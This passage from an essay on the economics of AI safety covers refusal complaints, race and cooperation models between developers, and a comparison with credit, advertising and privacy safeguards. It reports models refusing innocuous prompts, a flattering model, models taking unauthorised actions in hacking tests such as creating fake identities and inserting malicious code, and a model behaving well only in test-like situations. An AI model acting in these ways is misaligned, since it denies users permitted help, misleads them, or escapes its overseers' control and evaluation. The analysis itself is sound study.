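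Safety methods may face more commercial pressure because customers notice refusals immediately but seldom notice a disaster that didn't happen. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports a complaint by Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, whose coding sessions switched to an older model even when the only message was "hello!". Business customers can leave over such refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one hacking evaluation, compared with 59% for an earlier model, but Fortune (2026) warns that it may also refuse people who are trying to fix security flaws. Such refusals had already driven Hugging Face to an alternative.

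Some users prefer the riskier product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many people attached to the older model's warm, flattering manner protested. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, shortly before the parents sued over their son's death, which they blamed on the same model. The protest is only indirect evidence about safety, since OpenAI was mainly replacing an old model with a new one. But it fits OpenAI's earlier fear that a text watermark would drive users away.

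Customers seem willing to pay for safety when they would suffer from the failure themselves. For example, a company can charge for preventing its coding agent from deleting a client's files. Preventing a model from helping a stranger build a biological weapon protects everyone, including competitors' customers, but it makes the service worse for the company's own biology users.

### Would competitors race or cooperate?

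*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worst version of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI is safe.

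A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind losing to a safe rival, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader will choose:

*safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the second team and losing 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it would take the risk. At 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity were 1,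 the chance would be 80%.

Extra teams make this worse because they shrink the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. At an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

In the model, one winner takes everything, safety always slows a team down, and no regulator or agreement can restrain the teams. None of these assumptions fits today's market very well. Several companies sell competing models, and some safety training costs almost nothing. The assumptions might fit better if one company's AI began to improve itself far too fast for its rivals to keep up.

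Askell, Brundage and Hadfield reply that companies may be able to cooperate, depending on what each expects the others to do. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two developers each get 8 if both keep a strict safety standard and 4 if both drop it. If only one keeps it, that developer gets 2 and the other gets 7. A developer that thinks its rival will keep the standard with probability *p* should keep it too when:

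*8p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 7p + 4(1 − p)*

This holds when *p* is at least two-thirds. Trust is therefore enough to sustain the standard, but the standard can collapse if developers lose that trust. If the payoff for being the only developer to drop the standard were 9 instead of 7, a developer would do better by dropping it whatever its rival did, so trust wouldn't sustain the standard.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each changing one value in this calculation. Greater trust raises *p*. Larger shared benefits raise the 8, and better protection for a company that keeps the standard alone raises the 2. A smaller reward for cheating lowers the 7, and greater shared harm from a race lowers the 4. They assume that companies can observe each other's conduct well enough to form accurate beliefs, and that cheating alone doesn't bring a decisive advantage.

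Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, while Askell and colleagues want more openness so that companies can trust each other. These positions are compatible if companies share evidence about their safety practices without revealing how close they are to the next breakthrough. Outside auditors could help, since they can confirm that a company ran its safety tests without publishing how capable the model is.

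Recent events give some support to both papers. OpenAI's warning that it might adjust its requirements shows that a rival's conduct can affect a company's safety standards. But in September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on shared standards, with or without government support, and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The White House accord includes several of the main competitors but no Chinese developer, so a company that wants to leave can still cite competition from a rival outside the accord as a reason.

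### How AI safety compares with the commercial cases

| | Monotonic credit models | Meta's housing-ad system | Differential privacy | AI safety methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of cost | Up to about 3% of AUC | About 12% more to reach the same number of people | Almost nothing for Gboard, about 14 points for VaultGemma | Almost nothing to two-thirds of a reasoning score, or weeks of delay |
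| Who is harmed without it | Borrowers and the lender | People who don't see the ad | People in the data | Users, and people who never used the model |
| Can an outsider verify its use? | Partly, from refusal letters | Yes, with paired ads | Rarely | Refusals yes, internal tests mostly no |
| Are rivals bound too? | Only by the duty to give reasons | No | No | Partly |
| Does harm appear in time to correct it? | Usually, as loans go bad | Yes, while ads are running | Not always, since nobody can recall leaked data | Sometimes, during testing |

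Like differential privacy, AI safety methods can reduce accuracy very little or severely, depending on the product and the method. The largest losses mostly come from early or simple techniques. Safety methods differ from the other techniques less in how much accuracy they lose than in who is harmed and what outsiders can see.

A lender with an absurd credit model loses money on its own loans, so it has a reason to fix the model. The worst harms from AI, however, could fall mainly on people who have no contract with the developer. Safety methods that prevent those harms are more like Meta's ad system, which mostly benefits people who aren't Meta's customers. But Meta could pass the cost on to advertisers without their noticing, whereas an AI developer can't hide a refusal from the person who receives it.

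Outsiders can check some safeguards by using the product, as they did at trivial cost in the 120-question test of Fable 5, but they can't check a company's internal decisions this way. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. If OpenAI relaxed that evaluation, customers would see no change in the product, except that new models might arrive sooner. An auditor could detect the change only with access to internal records, access that Guidehouse never had at Meta.

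Timing is the hardest point to judge, but some AI failures have appeared early enough to correct. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities and insert malicious code into a public software project. Such incidents have led developers to rethink some of their safety assumptions, much as lenders learn from bad loans. The attack on Hugging Face led directly to OpenAI's two-week pause.

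A lender can survive a year of bad loans and withdraw the model that approved them, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. That is why OpenAI gave its downloadable model extra tests in 2025. A model that behaves well only in situations resembling its tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to, might also give no warning before a serious failure. To prevent such harms, a company has to pay for safety before it has losses to learn from.
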